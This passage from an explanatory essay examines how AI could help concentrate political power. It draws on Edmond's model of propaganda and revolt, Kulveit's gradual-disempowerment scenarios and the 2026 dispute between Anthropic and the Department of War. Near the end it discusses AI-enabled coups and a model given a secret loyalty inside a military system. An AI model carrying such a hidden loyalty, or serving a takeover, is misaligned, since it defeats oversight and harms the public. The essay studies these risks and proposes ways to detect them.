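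Fabricated content plays a smaller part in these scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues list very realistic deepfakes and clever propaganda bots among the risks for which societies have not yet developed "antibodies", the habits and common knowledge that help people cope with a new danger. They also warn that a remedy for one problem can weaken people in other ways. If citizens ask the state to protect them from harmful AI content, the state gains power over what they may say, much as India's government did with its three-hour deadline.

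*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption matters a great deal for critics, because if automation stalled with machines doing nine-tenths of a ministry's work, the remaining officials could become harder to replace, and each could do more damage by resigning or leaking. People lose this leverage only when the last indispensable jobs disappear. The scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues therefore requires progress to continue until then, though it does not require a sudden jump in AI ability.

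### Edmond's model of revolt

Neither account includes much about how opponents learn that others object. The economist Chris Edmond (2013) studies this in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* by treating a revolt as a problem of guessing what everyone else will do.

The model has one ruler and a large number of citizens. The ruler's strength, θ, is the share of citizens who must join a revolt to bring him down, so at θ = 0.3 a revolt succeeds if more than 30% join. Taking part costs each person *p*, and success is worth 1 to those who took part. A person therefore joins only if she thinks the chance of success is greater than *p*. The ruler knows θ, but each citizen has only an impression of it:

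impression = θ + *a* + error.

Here *a* is the exaggeration the ruler adds through propaganda, and the error differs from person to person. The ruler has to give something up to exaggerate. Citizens know that he exaggerates and allow for it, but they can't see how much he exaggerates.

Without any exaggeration the answer is simple. Assume that, before forming their impressions, citizens regard every value of θ as equally likely. A citizen who is just undecided has no idea where her impression ranks among everyone's, so she regards every level of turnout as equally likely. The chance that turnout exceeds θ is then 1 − θ. She is undecided when this equals *p*, so rulers fall if their strength is below

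θ\* = 1 − *p*.

If *p* is 0.5, every ruler with a strength below 0.5 falls.

Exaggeration changes this a great deal. The figures below come from a simple version of the model, with *p* = 0.5, a constant cost *c* per unit of exaggeration, and normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. A ruler who survives receives θ, minus the share of citizens who revolted, minus the cost of his exaggeration. He receives nothing if he falls, so rulers who expect to fall don't exaggerate.

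| Situation | Cost of exaggeration, *c* | Size of errors, σ | Rulers fall if θ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exaggeration | – | Any | 0.50 |
| Ruler can exaggerate | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Exaggeration becomes cheaper | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Impressions become less accurate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Both changes together | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

When *c* is 0.5 and σ is 0.1, about 98% of citizens would revolt against a ruler with a strength of 0.3 if he could not exaggerate, and he would fall easily. If he can exaggerate, only about 2% would. Citizens are no more gullible than before, but they cannot tell a fairly strong ruler from a weak one who is bluffing, because every ruler whose true strength is between 0.17 and 0.47 chooses to appear as strong as 0.47. They also know that their neighbours have the same difficulty, so most stay at home.

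Surprisingly, propaganda is more effective when people's impressions are accurate, because those impressions are then close together and a modest exaggeration moves nearly everyone from joining to staying home. Edmond finds that once citizens have enough information, the ruler's chances of survival improve, whereas making information harder to manipulate can reduce them. New media can therefore help either side. They tend to help a ruler who can control additional outlets at little extra cost, as with a few radio stations, and to help his opponents when each additional source is expensive to control.

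### Does the model fit content that may be fake?

The model fits AI-generated content in one important respect, because propaganda in the model works even though everyone knows about it. A government that publishes AI-made videos of enormous loyal crowds can succeed even if nobody believes them, as long as people remain unsure how many supporters it really has.

Generative AI probably lowers *c* and raises σ at the same time. It makes exaggeration easier, which helps the ruler, but it also fills the internet with material from pranksters, fraudsters and foreigners, which makes everyone's impressions less accurate. In the simple version above, only the product of *c* and σ matters, so a fivefold fall in *c* and a fivefold rise in σ cancel out. The real changes need not be equal, but this is a reason to doubt that easier fabrication must favour rulers.

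Several assumptions limit how far the result applies. People's errors are independent in the model, whereas a viral deepfake misleads many people in the same way at once. Only the ruler can manipulate information. The model has no opposition leader, and no activist who could fake a crowd of protesters as easily as the government fakes a crowd of supporters. Citizens also learn everything from impressions that the ruler can distort, although real people can see some events for themselves or ask a relative in the army.

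Edmond's model also leaves out journalists. Their most valuable contribution is often evidence that everyone shares, like the tape of Vladimiro Montesinos bribing a congressman in Peru. More doubt weakens the ruler's exaggeration, but it also lets people dismiss such a tape as fake. The model contains no shared evidence of this kind, so it omits that loss to the ruler's opponents.

The two scenarios change other quantities in the model. Monitoring and arrests raise *p*. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, only rulers with θ below 0.2 fall, even without exaggeration. AI that replaces soldiers, officials and workers raises θ, because the ruler can survive a larger revolt or a longer strike. Once θ reaches 1, he survives even if everybody joins, so honest reporting cannot bring him down.

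### A main route or a minor aid?

One reading is that weakening critics is a main route to concentrated power. On that view, a would-be autocrat must get through a dangerous period in which he still needs other people, and AI helps him by keeping them uninformed, frightened or unsure of one another. Another reading is that AI concentrates power mainly by replacing soldiers, officials and workers, and that damage to critics helps only a little.

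The argument for replacement is that someone who controls an obedient automated army does not need to win arguments. In the cases so far, the worst harm to critics also came from arrests, indictments and threats, which required no deepfakes. The strongest evidence that AI reduces protest is about facial recognition bought by Chinese police. If persuasion were the main obstacle for rulers, fabricated content would probably have helped them more by now.

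Nobody has yet replaced an army with AI, and doing so would take years of budgets, contracts, tests and changes to the law. Many people would have to approve these steps or fail to notice them. A reporter who reveals that only the president's office controls a new police system could stop it while the president still needs a legislature to fund it and engineers to install it. Ten years later, the same story might change nothing. Critics therefore seem most useful before the replacement happens.

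This makes some critics much more important than others. A defence reporter, a member of an audit office and an engineer at an AI company may each have a better chance of stopping an AI-enabled coup than a dissident with a million followers. There are also fewer such people, and they are easier to intimidate. AI-written harassment that hardly affected public debate could still do great harm if it silenced the one engineer who had seen the training data, though no case described here shows that happening.

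The argument about timing also does not prove that generative AI would be what weakens the critics. A government might weaken them as much by classifying the contracts or prosecuting the first person who leaked one.

### AI companies as incumbents and as checks

The companies that build AI have a role in both scenarios. They are incumbents, with money, lobbyists and control over systems that others depend on, and Davidson and his co-authors count the companies' leaders among the possible plotters. But the companies can also refuse to help a government. Platform owners, who decide how many people see a post, can likewise help or resist. They can delete an activist's account on a ministry's orders, or remove the government's own app, as happened with Venezuela's VenApp.

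A dispute in 2026 tested whether an AI company could restrain a government. Anthropic had supplied its model Claude to the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, reports that the company loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept.

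The company's chief executive publicly refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that a promise to obey the law would not limit surveillance enough, because the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for huge numbers of people. Amodei did not mention journalists, but such a system could easily show which official had been near a reporter in the week before a story appeared. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because AI was not yet reliable enough, and he did not rule them out in future.

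The government responded by using powers that no critic has. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. The department also designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the administration banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the company presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The department still wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

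Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August the California court found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). The court wrote of the government's evidence, "The record is slim." But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic said in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. That month, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take up the case,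 because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government has an argument besides its wish for surveillance. Nobody elected Amodei, and a private company that can decide what an army may do is itself a concentration of power. Anthropic replied that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. The appeals judges had a more technical worry. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing in May, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Davidson and his co-authors similarly fear that a company that can change a model inside a military system might also give it a secret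 loyalty. They would address this risk with audits and several suppliers. A blacklist removes one supplier and doesn't make the others' models any easier to inspect.

The refusal was most effective at informing the public, who learned without a leak what the department wanted and which uses the company found unacceptable. It also showed opponents that others objected. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor, as did 149 former judges and a group of retired senior officers.

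It worked less well as an obstacle. Before Anthropic's deadline passed, Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon had already signed an agreement with Elon Musk's xAI and was close to one with Google. A government needs only one willing supplier. If four suppliers each had an even chance of refusing, independently, the chance that all four would refuse is 1 in 16. Other companies can also see from the punishment what may happen to them if they refuse, which works like a rise in *p* in Edmond's model. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier without disruption. The dispute does not show whether any agency later used AI for mass surveillance or had planned to.

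### Evidence that would separate the readings

Montesinos's bribes in Peru showed that he most feared losing control of television, which suggests one test for rulers with automated police and armies. If they kept spending heavily on propaganda, censorship and harassing reporters, they would presumably still need people's cooperation. If they let that spending fall and tolerated a hostile press without losing control, the better explanation would be that machines had replaced the people whose cooperation they once needed.

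| What to watch | Critics are a main obstacle if | Replacement matters more if |
|---|---|---|
| Failed power grabs | Leaks and refusals by officials stop them | Loyal AI systems fail, or rival systems defeat them |
| Successful power grabs | Attacks on the press come years earlier | Automation of the army and civil service comes first, with the press still free |
| Mass protests and strikes | They still force out rulers who use AI heavily | They grow as large as before but achieve less |
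| Public money | Governments that tax AI profits still respond to exposed scandals | They respond less, even where reporting has not declined |
| Refusals by AI companies | Publicity or a court restores the limits | Governments get the same service from another supplier |

Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that would help with the fourth row. They want statisticians to report AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and researchers to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for more than a century, so a lasting fall would be easy to see, though it would not by itself show that the government had stopped responding to citizens.

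Most of these signs could appear in either order or at the same time, because a ruler who automates his army has good reason to attack the reporters who write about it. Some would also come too late, since by the time a general strike fails to trouble a government, nobody may be able to act on that evidence. Contracts for AI in the police, the army and the civil service offer an earlier sign, especially the terms on who can change a system's instructions and who can inspect the logs. The public can read those terms only if governments publish them or somebody leaks them.
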